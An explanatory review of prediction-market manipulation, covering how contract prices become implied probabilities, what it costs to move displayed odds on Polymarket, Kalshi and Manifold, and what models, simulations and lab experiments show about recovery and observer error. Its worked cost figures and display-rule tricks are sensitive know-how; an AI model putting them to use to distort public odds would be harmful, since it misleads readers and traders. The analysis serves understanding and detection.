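# How easily prediction-market odds can be manipulated, and what that means for the journalists and AI systems that cite them

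## What a market price means and how it can be moved

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Trading continues until the event happens or the deadline passes, and news reports quote the going price as a percentage. In June 2025, while President Trump was considering an attack on Iran's nuclear programme, prediction-market prices implied a 58% chance of US strikes that week, according to the magazine Asterisk (2026). Many Middle East experts were dismissing the idea at the time, but it later emerged that seven B-2 bombers were already on their way.

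The 58% could have come from thousands of small bettors who had all read the same newspapers, a handful of professionals, one rich person with a strong opinion, an official who had seen the orders, or somebody who wanted the public to think that war was close. The figure looks the same in every case. How much a manipulator must spend to shift a price, how long the shift lasts and how an outsider might notice it are empirical questions, and the answers vary a good deal from market to market.

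Prediction-market prices matter more than they used to because they now appear outside the betting sites. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) lists data partnerships with Dow Jones, CNN, CNBC and Fox, and AI search tools and chatbots now show the odds too. The amount of money traded has also grown. A proposed rule from the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), puts 2025 trading on the prediction markets registered with the CFTC at more than $25 billion (*Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026).

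### From a contract to a probability

Traders on a prediction market buy and sell what lawyers and regulators call event contracts. The law firm Dechert's guide *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* gives the example of a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on 15 March 2026. Suppose someone buys it for 75 cents. If ten inches fall, the contract pays $1 and the buyer makes 25 cents. If only seven inches fall, the buyer loses the 75 cents. Settlement is the decision on what a contract pays, based on a source or figure named in advance.

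Every buyer of Yes needs someone to take the other side. In the example from Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?*, one user pays 60 cents for Yes and another pays 40 cents for No, which makes up the dollar that one of them will collect. A trader who thinks the true chance is 70% should buy Yes at 60 cents, which tends to push the price up. The price stops moving when nobody with money to spend thinks either side is underpriced. This is why people read a price of 62 cents as an implied probability of 62%.

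The traders in a prediction market disagree with each other and have very different amounts of money. The market has no belief of its own, although Polymarket, one of the two largest platforms, tells its users that the price directly represents the market's belief.

The economist Charles Manski worked out how much this matters. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumes that each trader has a fixed budget, cares only about expected winnings, and is no richer or poorer for being an optimist. Write π for the price and q for a trader's own estimate of the chance. Everyone with q above π then spends the whole budget on Yes, and everyone with q below π spends it on No. The two sides hold equal numbers of contracts, at π and 1 − π each, so the price has to settle where the Yes side's share of the money equals π. Since budgets are unrelated to beliefs, share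 of money is also share of people:

π = P(q > π)

At a price of 75 cents, three quarters of the traders think the chance is better than 75%. The average estimate across all traders can be almost anywhere between π² and 2π − π², where π is the price in dollars, so here between 56% and 94%. It is near the low end if the pessimistic quarter think the event is impossible and the rest put its chance barely above 75%, and near the high end if the optimists are certain and the pessimists are barely below 75%. The same formula gives a range of 34% to 82% for the 58% on Iran. The range is widest for prices near 50 cents and shrinks towards zero as the price approaches 0 or $1.

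Manski assumes, unrealistically, that traders stake everything on the slightest edge. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz centre their reply, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006), on this assumption. They instead give traders some caution about losing money, in the standard form that economists call log utility. A trader with wealth y who puts the probability of the event at q then buys y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts at price π, so the purchase grows with the gap between belief and price. Purchases and sales across all traders balance exactly when the price equals the average belief. Under other assumptions about caution, the price differs from that average, typically by no more than a percentage point or so when opinions are moderately spread, and by more when they are widely spread.

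They also applied their model to a real case, the 2004 US election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on President Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while polls found that about 62% of the public thought Bush the likelier winner. Each set of assumptions they used to reconcile the two numbers put the average belief about Bush's chances close to 55%. This assumes that traders and the public held similar views, and their model works best for prices near 50 cents anyway. Still, their account seems the more believable of the two for an ordinary market with many modest bettors.

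The disagreement hardly matters for manipulation, because both papers find that the price weights beliefs by money when traders' beliefs and budgets are correlated. Manski says the formula then describes the population of dollars instead of the population of traders. Wolfers and Zitzewitz get an average of beliefs weighted by wealth. Suppose ten traders have $1,000 each, and nine put the chance of an event at 30% while one puts it at 90%. With log utility, the price is 36 cents, the plain average. If the tenth trader had $11,000 instead, the price would be 63 cents, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. In Manski's model, the same change would raise the price from 30 to 55 cents.

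Wolfers and Zitzewitz defend weighting by wealth: if good forecasters get richer over time, their views ought to count for more. That is a fair point about people who made their money in the market, but it doesn't apply to someone who made it elsewhere and brings it in for the week. As Vincent points out in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*, much of the evidence that prediction markets beat polls comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university project that caps each trader at $500. Kalshi and Polymarket have no such cap.

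### How one order moves the price

Most trading on Polymarket and Kalshi goes through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. Here is an invented example for a Yes contract that pays $1.

| Price | Contracts for sale | Contracts wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 61¢ | 4,000 | |
| 57¢ | 3,000 | |
| 54¢ | 2,000 | |
| 52¢ | 1,000 | |
| 50¢ | | 1,500 |
| 48¢ | | 2,500 |
| 45¢ | | 4,000 |

If the lowest asking price is 52 cents and the highest bid is 50 cents, the gap between them, called the spread, is 2 cents. Polymarket displays the midpoint, so a visitor would see 51%.

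Someone now buys 6,000 contracts at whatever price it takes. The order costs $3,310 and uses up everything for sale at 52, 54 and 57 cents. The lowest remaining ask is 61 cents and the best bid is still 50, so the spread is 11 cents. When the spread is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket shows the last trade price instead of the midpoint, so the display jumps to 57%. If the same person then posts a $58 bid for 100 contracts at 58 cents each, the spread narrows to 3 cents and Polymarket shows the midpoint again, which is now 59.5%, even though no further trade has taken place.

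To move the price, the buyer spent $3,310 on 6,000 contracts. If the true chance is still 51%, the contracts are worth $3,060 on average, so the expected loss is $250. Selling them straight back to the original bidders would bring in $2,850, a certain loss of $460 before any fees. Estimates of the cost of manipulation can differ widely depending on whether they count the cash spent or the loss.

Liquidity is how much money can change hands before the price moves by a given amount. With ten times as many contracts at each level, the same order would have filled entirely at 52 cents and left the displayed odds at 51%. Price impact is the inverse: how far the price moves per dollar of one-sided trading. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated it from 173.7 million Polymarket trades by fitting, for each contract, a straight line between net dollars of buying and the change in price. Only 43% of the contracts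 they examined showed a clear upward slope. In those contracts, the median net buying or selling that accompanied a five-point move was $21,773, and medians by topic ranged from $6,800 for culture to $110,183 for sports. These figures measure net trading as prices changed, not anyone's losses.

A large purchase uses up the lowest offers in the order book, which raises the price. Some sellers then raise their own offers because they cannot rule out that the buyer knows something. This makes further shares more expensive for an honest bettor, but it helps a manipulator, whose aim is to move the price.

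Some markets replace all or part of the order book with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at prices set by a formula. In the best-known formula, the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, pushing the price up from p₀ to p₁ costs b × ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)), where the operator chooses b. Going from 51% to 57% costs $131 if b is 1,000 and about $3,270 if b is 25,000. A trader can therefore calculate in advance how much a given distortion will cost.

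News reports more often mention volume, the total amount traded. Volume is a poor stand-in for liquidity because it measures past trades, which are a weak guide to how many offers are waiting now. The platforms' headline totals also don't reflect a typical market. Asterisk estimates that sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume. Across both big platforms, the median volume was $82,000 for markets on risks such as wars and bank failures. For markets on indicators like inflation or recession, the median had fallen to $13,000 by the end of 2025.

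Open interest is the total value of contracts that traders hold and that have not yet paid out. When a new Yes buyer trades with a new No buyer, volume and open interest both rise. If the Yes buyer later sells to somebody else, volume rises again but open interest does not change.

### Three platforms

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can see which account bought what and when, though accounts are identified by strings of characters, not names. It also has a separate US arm on a regulated exchange. Kalshi is an exchange under CFTC regulation, and its trader records are private. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Standardizes Swap-Reporting Relief for Event Contracts* describes conditions that require exchanges of this type to publish the time, contract, quantity and price of each trade, while fuller data go to the regulator. An outsider can therefore see twenty purchases on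 Kalshi without knowing whether one customer made them all. Manifold runs mostly on play money, lets users write their own questions and uses an automated market maker, which has made it convenient for experiments.

A final CFTC rule will move event contracts to the reporting system for futures from 29 January 2027 and require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). This will give US regulators more information, but collecting the data does not make it public, so the rule does little to help a journalist checking a Kalshi price.

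The subject throughout is prediction markets. Cryptocurrency exchanges come in only where researchers first developed there a method for detecting fake trades.

### Honest bets, manipulation, wash trades and inside information

Suppose one trader's heavy buying raises a contract from 58 to 66 cents in ten minutes. The trader may simply think 58 cents was too low. Large traders, often called whales, can move a price on their own without wanting to. An honest buyer has reason to buy slowly and in small amounts, because each further contract costs more as the price rises.

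Manipulation is trading, or feeding false inputs to a market, in order to change what people infer from its price or volume. Someone who buys for that purpose wants the price to jump, so they have reason to buy fast and when few sellers are active. They also have reason to accept a loss on the trade, because they are after something else, such as a headline or higher morale among a campaign's donors. Investigators can look for this pattern, although an impatient honest bettor trades in much the same way.

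A wash trade is a trade between accounts under common control or in collusion, and it can raise volume without moving the price. If one person passes 1,000 contracts back and forth between two accounts a hundred times at 50 cents, the volume grows by $50,000, while open interest and that person's real position do not change. Anyone who takes that volume as a sign that many people stand behind the price will be mistaken. Researchers who have looked for wash trading on Polymarket have found a substantial amount.

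Unlike manipulation, trading on inside information can make the price more accurate. An official who knows that an attack is coming and buys Yes pushes the price towards the truth. In *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, Overton and Pan (2026) found a spike in bets on war an hour before the 2026 strikes began. If insiders placed those bets, the people who sold to them have a grievance, but readers who saw the odds then got a better forecast. US law may punish insiders as well as manipulators. According to Dechert, the CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory in February 2026 about two cases of insider trading and fraud on Kalshi.

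These are hard to tell apart from the trades alone, even with public records. In November 2026 *The New York Times* reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged large winning bets on the Nebraska and Michigan Senate races, placed before the release of polls that favoured the same candidates. In *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, Abrams (2026) traced the linked accounts and found a long history of big speculative trades. The trader had held the positions until Election Day instead of cashing in when the polls came out, and may have put $153,000 on the Nebraska race after its poll was public. Two experts who reviewed the findings saw no strong sign of foul play. The trader could still have had leaked information, but an appetite for risk explains the bets about as well. Ibrahim and Zaki avoid the problem of motive by defining a price dislocation as a move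 of at least five percentage points backed by unusually one-sided trading.

Kalshi told the news agency AFP that other buyers cancel out manipulation, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026). If so, reversion, the share of an artificial price change that later trading undoes, should be close to 100%, and the price should recover before many people quote the wrong number. A reasonable argument for this claim is that a manipulator who overpays gives anyone who knows better a chance to profit by taking the other side of the trade.

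## What economic models predict about a trader who wants to mislead

Kalshi argues that a manipulator's losses pay other people to correct the price. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model this argument formally and go further, concluding that prices can be more accurate when traders know somebody may be trying to distort them than when nobody is. Later models, in which traders have limited money and dislike risk, are less reassuring.

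### Manipulators as a subsidy

Hanson and Oprea start from economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model of insider trading. In Kyle's model, an informed trader has private information about a contract's value, while noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, such as loyalty, boredom or a need for cash. Market makers set the prices and see only the total of everyone's orders, so they raise the price a little whenever there is more buying than selling, in case the buyers know something. The informed trader makes money because the market makers can't tell which orders are his and which come from noise traders.

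Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator to this model, who has a target price and is willing to lose money to move the market price closer to it. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and how widely it varies.

The manipulator's average target does not affect the price if other traders know it. For example, if everyone knows that a candidate's rich friends tend to buy 1,000 more Yes contracts than they sell, market makers treat net buying of 1,000 as normal and raise the price only for purchases beyond that.

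Variation in the target can actually improve the price. A simplified calculation, which treats the manipulator's orders as random, shows how. Say that research would reveal what a contract is really worth, and that this typically differs from the current price by σᵥ = 20 cents. Noise traders' net orders typically vary by σᵤ = 1,000 contracts. (Both are standard deviations.) In Kyle's framework, if n people do the same research, each can expect to earn

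σᵥσᵤ / ((n + 1)√n)

and after they have traded, the price typically misses the contract's true value by σᵥ/√(n + 1). A lone researcher would make $100, while two would make $47 each. If the research costs $80, only one person bothers, and the typical error is 14 cents.

Suppose a manipulator's unpredictable orders double the total noise to 2,000 contracts. All the profits double too. Two researchers would then make $94 each, partly from the manipulator's losses, so a second person finds the work worthwhile and the typical error falls to 11.5 cents.

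An individual manipulator can still succeed on a given day. With two researchers in the market, each 1,000 contracts of unexpected buying raises the price by about 4.7 cents. If traders expect the manipulator to buy 1,000 contracts and he buys 3,000, the price rises by more than 9 cents with no new information to justify it. If he buys none, the price ends up nearly 5 cents too low. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that a given purchase moves the price and that accuracy improves only on average, over all the aims a manipulator might have had and all the information anyone might hold. He adds that the theory offers no absolute guarantee.

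Manipulators and insiders with real information can both move the price, because market makers can't tell them apart. An order therefore moves the price most in markets where some traders might have inside information, such as a contract on a secret military operation.

Average accuracy is also little reassurance to a journalist, who quotes one price at one moment. Manipulators can choose when to trade, and they have good reason to pick a time when many people are watching the odds, such as the evening of a debate. A market could therefore become more accurate over the year and still mislead more people.

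### What the argument needs

Hanson and Oprea assume, among other things, that traders don't mind risk, have no budget limits and pay no transaction costs. They also assume that there is a single, rational manipulator, and that everyone knows how strongly that manipulator wants to move the price. They acknowledge that one can reasonably question how far such a model applies to real markets. A software engineer who quoted these assumptions on Overcoming Bias wanted Hanson and Oprea to work out the average case and the worst case, and complained that an unlimited budget is neither.

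The models' prediction depends heavily on the budget assumption. When noise doubles in the example above, a lone researcher has to double their bets to keep the price as accurate as before. If they can't afford that or won't take the risk, and keep betting the same amounts, the typical error rises from 14 to 18 cents. So the same manipulator improves the price if informed traders have ample money to bet and makes it worse if they don't. Bayesian Investor's *manipulating futures markets* (2004) calls the theory unconvincing because real traders are risk-averse.

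Traders also have to be right, on average, about the manipulator's aims. If they expect equal pressure from both sides and one side always buys an extra 1,000 contracts, the price in the example will always be 4.7 cents too high. People can learn to correct for such a habit in markets that repeat every week, but presidential elections happen only every four years, and the wealthy traders involved differ each time. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) also describe a paradox in which the more accurate the public believes a market to be, the more a wealthy partisan gains by distorting it. A market that has just signed a deal with a television network may therefore attract a kind of trader that people cannot learn about from its history.

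Traders must also be able to obtain the relevant information. They can spend extra profits on a private poll or a better weather model, but they can't pay to learn what a president is thinking. If everybody knew that nobody could be informed, market makers would ignore all orders and a manipulator couldn't move the odds. But if traders suspect that insiders exist and can't become insiders themselves, a manipulator can pass for one, and no amount of profit will bring in the research that would expose the mistake.

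Fees can also keep a price wrong. If a contract is overpriced by 2 cents, but correcting it costs traders 3 cents in fees and the cost of tying up money until settlement, it will stay overpriced.

Real markets provide some evidence of the subsidy. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi and found that customers systematically bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. Their losses help cover what market makers lose to better-informed traders. Uninformed money therefore seems to sustain these markets, as Hanson and Oprea's argument requires. But it comes mostly from optimists rather than manipulators, and the study does not show that the optimists' losses lead anyone to do more research.

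### Why a shocked price comes only part of the way back

The calculation with the researchers covers a single round of trading, so it can't describe what happens in the hours or weeks after a manipulator buys. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) models the price trade by trade to generate predictions for a field experiment on Manifold. The experiment also found that prices only partly returned to their earlier levels.

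Their traders deal with an automated market maker that uses the constant-product rule. It holds a reserve of Y Yes shares and N No shares, each of which pays one unit of currency if it wins. The price of Yes is N/(N + Y). When someone spends x units on Yes, the program turns the money into x new Yes shares and x new No shares, and adds both to its reserves. It then hands over enough Yes shares, s, to bring the product of the reserves back to where it started:

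(Y + x − s)(N + x) = YN

Take reserves of 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No, so the price is 50%. Somebody who wants to display 55% has to spend about 105.5 units, which buys about 201 shares at an average of 52.5% of a unit each. The reserves are now about 904.5 Yes and 1,105.5 No, whose product is still a million. If the true chance is 50%, the 201 shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the expected loss is only about 5 units. Bigger moves look like this:

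| Price moved from 50% to | Units spent | Yes shares bought | Expected loss if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 105.5 | 201 | 5 |
| 60% | 225 | 408 | 21 |
| 70% | 528 | 873 | 91 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 2,667 | 667 |

The outlay for a five-point move is about 21 times the expected loss, and which figure matters depends on how much money the trader has. A student with 50 units can't make the move at all, however small the expected loss. A rich partisan can, and will get most of the money back on average. For the partisan, the move costs an average of 5 units, plus the discomfort of a gamble that ends in either a gain of 95 or a loss of 106. Small distortions are especially good value, because doubling the move from five points to ten roughly quadruples the expected loss.

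These are the costs of moving the price once. Offsetting Behaviour's *prediction market manipulation* (2010), a blog post about the early prediction market Intrade, argues that a manipulator can't buy the price signal and "just rents it". If other traders push the price back to 50%, the reserves return to 1,000 of each, and the manipulator has to spend another 105.5 units to restore the 55%. Ten rounds would take 1,055 units, of which the manipulator would lose about 50 on average.

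The cost of keeping the price distorted depends on how strongly other traders trade against the move. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, each trader has a fixed amount of money, a dislike of risk and their own estimate of the chance. Unlike traders in most earlier models, they also allow for the effect of their own orders on the price. Suppose the price jumps from 50% to 55%. Traders who put the chance below 55% now want No shares, or more of them than before. Those who put it above 55% still want Yes shares, but fewer, because they are now a worse deal. Both responses push the price back down.

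But they may not push the price all the way back to 50%, even if every trader is sure that 50% is right. The manipulator still holds 201 Yes shares, so the other traders would have to hold 201 No shares between them for the price to return to 50%. At exactly 50%, a No share is only a fair bet, and cautious traders don't take fair bets. These traders will hold No shares only while the price is high enough to reward them for the risk.

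A rough calculation of the gap assumes eleven traders with 100 units each, who all put the chance at 50% and have the log utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz used. Together they will hold about 44 No shares for every point the price is above 50%. The market maker's formula accounts for another 40 shares per point. The manipulator's 201 shares therefore leave the price about 2.4 points too high (201/84), so the traders undo 52% of the shock.

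Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations give 52.3% for this case. In their main set-up, the eleven traders disagree, with estimates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. After the market settles, an outsider buys enough Yes to raise the price by five points. Traders picked at random then adjust their holdings one at a time. On average over 10,000 runs, they undo 14.5% of the increase within three trades and 39.8% in the end, leaving the price at about 53%.

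| Number of traders | Share of the shock undone in the end |
|---|---|
| 11 | 39.8% |
| 21 | 57.1% |
| 31 | 67.1% |
| 41 | 74.4% |
| 51 | 79.3% |
| 61 | 82.0% |

More traders help because they bring more money and are together willing to take more of the other side of the manipulator's bet. How much they help depends on how their money compares with the market maker's reserves. By the rough calculation above, the same eleven traders would undo only about 10% of a five-point shock if the reserves were ten times as deep. The shock would cost the manipulator ten times as much, but more of it would last. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that something similar happens in very large markets, because an expensive distortion is harder for cautious traders to reverse and a big purchase looks more like the work of someone who knows something. So a deep market is expensive to move, but its price won't necessarily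 recover quickly once somebody has paid to move it.

Traders in the model can also learn from the price. A trader with learning rate λ gives the market price a weight of λ and their own estimate a weight of 1 − λ. When λ is 0.4, the market still undoes 33% of the shock, and when it is 0.8, the market undoes 16%. When λ is 1, all traders adopt the market price as their own estimate, so nobody sees a reason to trade and the whole distortion stays. Learning from the price is sensible for someone who believes that markets are accurate, but a market can correct itself only if enough traders think its price is wrong.

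### One rich bettor against a hundred others

Rasooly and Rozzi's outsider trades once and leaves. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whale who stays in the market and keeps valuing the contract at more than it is worth.

Smart and colleagues simulated a market with one whale and 100 ordinary bettors, who start with between $100 and $1,000 each. The contract's true value is hidden and drifts at random. At every step, each bettor gets a noisy signal of that value, combines it with their previous estimate, and places the order that best suits their budget and appetite for risk. The program matches buyers and sellers in random order and moves the price in the direction of excess demand. The whale ignores all signals and values the contract at 60 cents, about 10 cents too high. The researchers varied the whale's share of all the money in the market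 and ran 100 simulations at each level.

The whale needed about 40% of the money to cause what they consider a meaningful error. That is a great deal, some 67 times the budget of the average bettor. They also derived a formula for the price at which buying and selling balance:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error about the value

A whale with 40% of the money and a 10-cent error thus makes the price 4 cents too high. This follows from Wolfers and Zitzewitz's wealth-weighted average, in which a trader doesn't need a minimum share of the money to move the price. With 20% of the money, the whale makes the price 2 cents too high, which is harder to see among the simulation's normal price fluctuations.

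The formula implies that deliberate manipulation is easier than the 40% suggests. The simulated whale believes the contract is worth 60 cents and stops buying at that price, but a manipulator can bid as though the event were certain. If the true value is 50 cents, this is equivalent to an error of 50 cents, so a manipulator with 10% of the money can raise the price by 5 cents. In this market, 10% is roughly $6,000, or about 11 times the average bettor's budget.

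How long the error lasts depends partly on how much cash the whale has. The formula assumes that nobody has built up any holdings yet, so it describes a whale with money still to spend. In the full simulation, the whale's purchases use up its budget, which is probably one reason Smart and colleagues call the distortions temporary. Well-informed bettors earned more when a whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea would expect.

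Recovery also depends on how the other bettors form their opinions. Stubborn bettors, who give little weight to new signals, correct errors slowly. In runs without a whale, however, stubbornness did little harm until its average level passed 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Herding bettors mix the market price into their own valuations. When Smart and colleagues gave a whale 30% of the money and tried five strengths of herding, small and moderate amounts barely changed the speed of recovery. When bettors relied entirely on the price, recovery slowed and the price swung back and forth. Rasooly and Rozzi's learning results are similar, with modest damage from some copying and severe damage from total copying, although the two models work quite differently.

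Moderate herding may be worse than those runs suggest if the whale has enough money to keep buying. In the formula, when bettors take in news at once and don't herd, a whale with 30% of the money achieves 30% of the price error it wants. That rises to 46% if everyone else gives the market price half the weight in their own valuations. The whale's buying raises the price, which raises other bettors' valuations, so they stop selling.

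Some of Smart and colleagues' modelling choices limit what their simulation can show about manipulators. All their bettors, including the whale, ignore the effect of their own orders on the price, whereas a real manipulator trades to move the price. The bettors' signals are right on average and independent of one another, so a false rumour never fools everybody at once. To check realism, they compare the simulated market's typical error, which ran from 7 to 30 cents depending on the settings, with the gap of 5 to 30 points between real prediction-market prices and *The Economist*'s state-level election forecasts in 2016 and 2020. Many different models would produce errors within a range that wide, and most of the range is larger than the distortions in question.

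Recovery times in either simulation can't be converted into hours or days, because a step doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of real time. Both simulations also keep the number of traders fixed, so no newcomer can read about a strange price and bet against it, and neither lets traders buy better information when a large trader has made it profitable. Those responses are the core of Hanson and Oprea's argument, so the simulations can't refute it and may well understate how much a busy market would correct. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders undo anywhere from 0 to 82% of a shock, depending on how many people are trading and how much they trust the price. Finding out where a given market falls in that range requires observing real traders.

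## Laboratory experiments with paid manipulators

In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets the contract's true value, gives traders private clues about it and chooses which traders to pay for distorting the price. The experimenter can then calculate the price that all the clues together justify and compare it with the trading price. In markets outside the laboratory, nobody can be certain what the price would have been without a suspicious purchase, or what the buyer wanted.

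Price accuracy is how close the price comes to what the traders jointly know. Observer error is how badly someone who watches the market, but has no private information and cannot trade, misjudges the event. Journalists and AI systems that cite the odds are observers, and they can go wrong by believing a distorted price or by distrusting an accurate one.

### When other traders cancel out the manipulators

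Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran an early test, published in 2006. Their contract paid one of three amounts. They told half the traders one of the two wrong amounts and told the other half the other, so the traders could identify the payout only by combining their information. In some markets, certain traders also earned a bonus based on the median trading price. Veiga and Vorsatz (2008) report in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* that these traders bid higher, but the price stayed as accurate as it was without the bonus. The other traders knew that the bonus gave some traders a reason to raise the price and allowed for it, much as Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts.

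Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) added outside observers, which that experiment lacked, in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*. Participants traded a contract worth either 0 or 100, and each had a clue that was right two times out of three. Observers had to guess the value from the prices alone. Prices only partly reflected the traders' clues but still helped observers guess better than chance. The researchers then gave some traders a target value, unrelated to the truth, and a bonus that grew with the share of observers who guessed it. These traders tried to move the price, but there was no sign that observers guessed less accurately as a result.

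Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, point out several reasons why this test was mild. The manipulators bore their own trading losses. They all shared a target, so each could leave the expensive trading to the others and still collect the bonus. Observers only had to choose between 0 and 100. An observer whose confidence in the right answer drops from 99% to 51% still makes the same guess, so the experiment could not detect that kind of harm.

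### One manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues then designed an experiment to favour the manipulator. They had in mind the Policy Analysis Market, a planned US market on geopolitical events. Its critics feared that terrorists would trade in it to mislead the authorities. A wealthy terrorist who wanted to hide a target would not care about losing money on the bets.

Eight traders bought and sold a contract that paid 100 units if the computer had picked Black and nothing if it had picked White. Each trader saw a clue that was right two times out of three. A clue for Black cancels out a clue for White, and each surplus clue for Black doubles the odds on Black. If five of the eight clues point to Black, the surplus is two, the odds are 4 to 1 and the justified price is 80. If six do, the surplus is four, the odds are 16 to 1 and the justified price is 94.

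Each trader had 300 units to spend. In 16 of the 20 three-minute rounds, a manipulator joined them with 1,200 units, a third of all the money. The manipulator knew the right colour and had no stake in the trading profits or losses. The manipulator's pay depended on thirty forecasters, who each divided 100 units between the two colours after watching the market. The manipulator earned $6.25 for a round if the forecasters put an average of half their units on the wrong colour, and $12.50 if they all put everything on it. Traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds.

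| Average over rounds | No manipulator | Manipulator present |
|---|---|---|
| Price when the contract paid 100 | 70.7 | 59.2 |
| Price when the contract paid 0 | 60.5 | 55.0 |
| Number of trades | 16.1 | 25.6 |

The correlation between the average price and the justified price was 0.69 in a session without manipulators and 0.59 in another where traders had extra cash to match the manipulator's money. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, so the price had become useless. But the price was a weak signal even without manipulation. Contracts that turned out to be worthless still traded at about 60 on average, and anyone who read that price as a probability would have been badly wrong. This makes it harder to say how manipulators would affect a market with more accurate prices.

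Forecasters who observed the market did worse than those in the 2008 experiment. The ten inexperienced forecasters tended to bet on the wrong colour, with a correlation of −0.51 between their bets and the truth. The correlation was close to zero for the twenty who had taken part before, as traders or forecasters. All of them would have done about as well or better by ignoring the market and splitting their money evenly.

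The forecasters could have learned something from the order book. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers, because they often accepted other people's. When a manipulator was present, open offers to sell outnumbered open bids by an average of 4.0 if the contract was worthless and 1.9 if it was worth 100. The five forecasters who earned the most responded to this balance, while the five who earned the least followed the price. The balance is of limited practical use because offers to sell were in the majority either way, so an observer would have to know what was normal. The averages also come from only eight rounds each. Deck and colleagues wonder, too, whether a cleverer manipulator would start placing misleading offers once people relied on the order book.

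The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds they played, while ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their starting money. Kalshi argues, as do Hanson and Oprea, that manipulators lose money to the people who correct them. In this experiment the manipulators mostly took money from the other traders, probably because they knew the answer. A government official who trades on a secret decision and wants to conceal it would have the same advantage.

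All these results come from one session per set-up. Twenty rounds with the same eight traders and four manipulators provide much less evidence than twenty rounds with different people each time would.

### A robot that looks like an insider

Veiga and Vorsatz ran 36 sessions with 432 students, using a computer program as the manipulator. Twelve students at a time traded a share worth 125, 375 or 525 units. In half the sessions, the program bought ten shares early in each five-minute round, bidding a little above the best existing bid each time, and later sold them all. It had no information about the share's value. The students knew that an uninformed program was trading, but not what it would do.

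The researchers also varied how they spread the information. In some sessions, six or all twelve students learned one value that the share did not have. In others, four students learned the exact value and the other eight learned nothing. The robot clearly raised the average price in only one situation, when four students knew the exact value and the share was worth just 125. The share then traded at an average of 303, compared with 234 without the robot. By the end of the round, the price was 237 with the robot and 213 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reader who checked the price halfway through would therefore have seen more distortion than one who waited for the close.

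One positive result among nine comparisons could be luck, but *Price manipulation in an experimental asset market*, an earlier experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz, found a stronger effect. Three of the twelve students knew the share's value, and the robot raised even the final price when the share was worth little. Some uninformed students took the robot's purchases as a sign that somebody knew the value was high, and pushed the price up further. This mistake is easier to make when people know that some traders are well informed.

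The rules did not let anyone sell shares they didn't own, which limited how much the informed students could sell to the robot. In the earlier experiment, the three informed students started with six shares between them, while the robot bought ten. In the later one, four informed students started with sixteen, which may explain why that market recovered by the close.

In the later experiment, the robot earned an average of between 1,391 and 1,502 units per round, depending on how the information was spread. This was more than the 1,367 units a trader could expect from doing nothing.

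### When observers suspect manipulation

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied what happens when observers know that someone may be manipulating the price. They ran 196 two-minute markets at the University of Exeter, in 14 sessions of twelve students each. Eight students traded three contracts, one for each possible state of the world. Each trader knew one state that was false, and together they had enough information to identify the true one. The other four students acted as managers, who saw the price of every trade, but not the open bids and offers, and then voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. A policy that matched the true state paid each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost them 400, and the status quo paid 100. A manager therefore had reason to vote for a policy only if they were at least 62.5% sure it was right.

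In some markets, two of the eight traders earned 1,000 units if the managers adopted a particular wrong policy. In half of the sessions, everyone knew whether these manipulators were present. In the other half, the managers and the remaining traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

| | No manipulators, and everyone knows | No manipulators, but others unsure | Manipulators, and everyone knows | Manipulators, but others unsure |
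|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state has the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes that follow the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Votes for the correct policy | 88% | 71% | 53% | 47% |

When there were no manipulators, prices still indicated the true state despite the suspicion of manipulation. But managers followed the prices less often, and their votes were worth 37% less than if they had always backed the option with the highest price. Correct votes fell from 88% to 71%, though with only seven sessions in each group, this could be chance (p = 0.065). The evidence for the rise in votes for the status quo is stronger.

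Managers did even worse when manipulators were present, partly because prices pointed to the wrong state more often. But always following the highest price would still have earned more than the status quo on average, while the managers' actual votes earned less. When they knew that manipulators were at work, they cast 30% of their votes for a policy that the prices did not favour, and they would have done better to abstain. They also made too little use of the size of the price gap. In markets with known manipulators, when the top price was at least four times the next one, it pointed to the true state 14 times out of 15.

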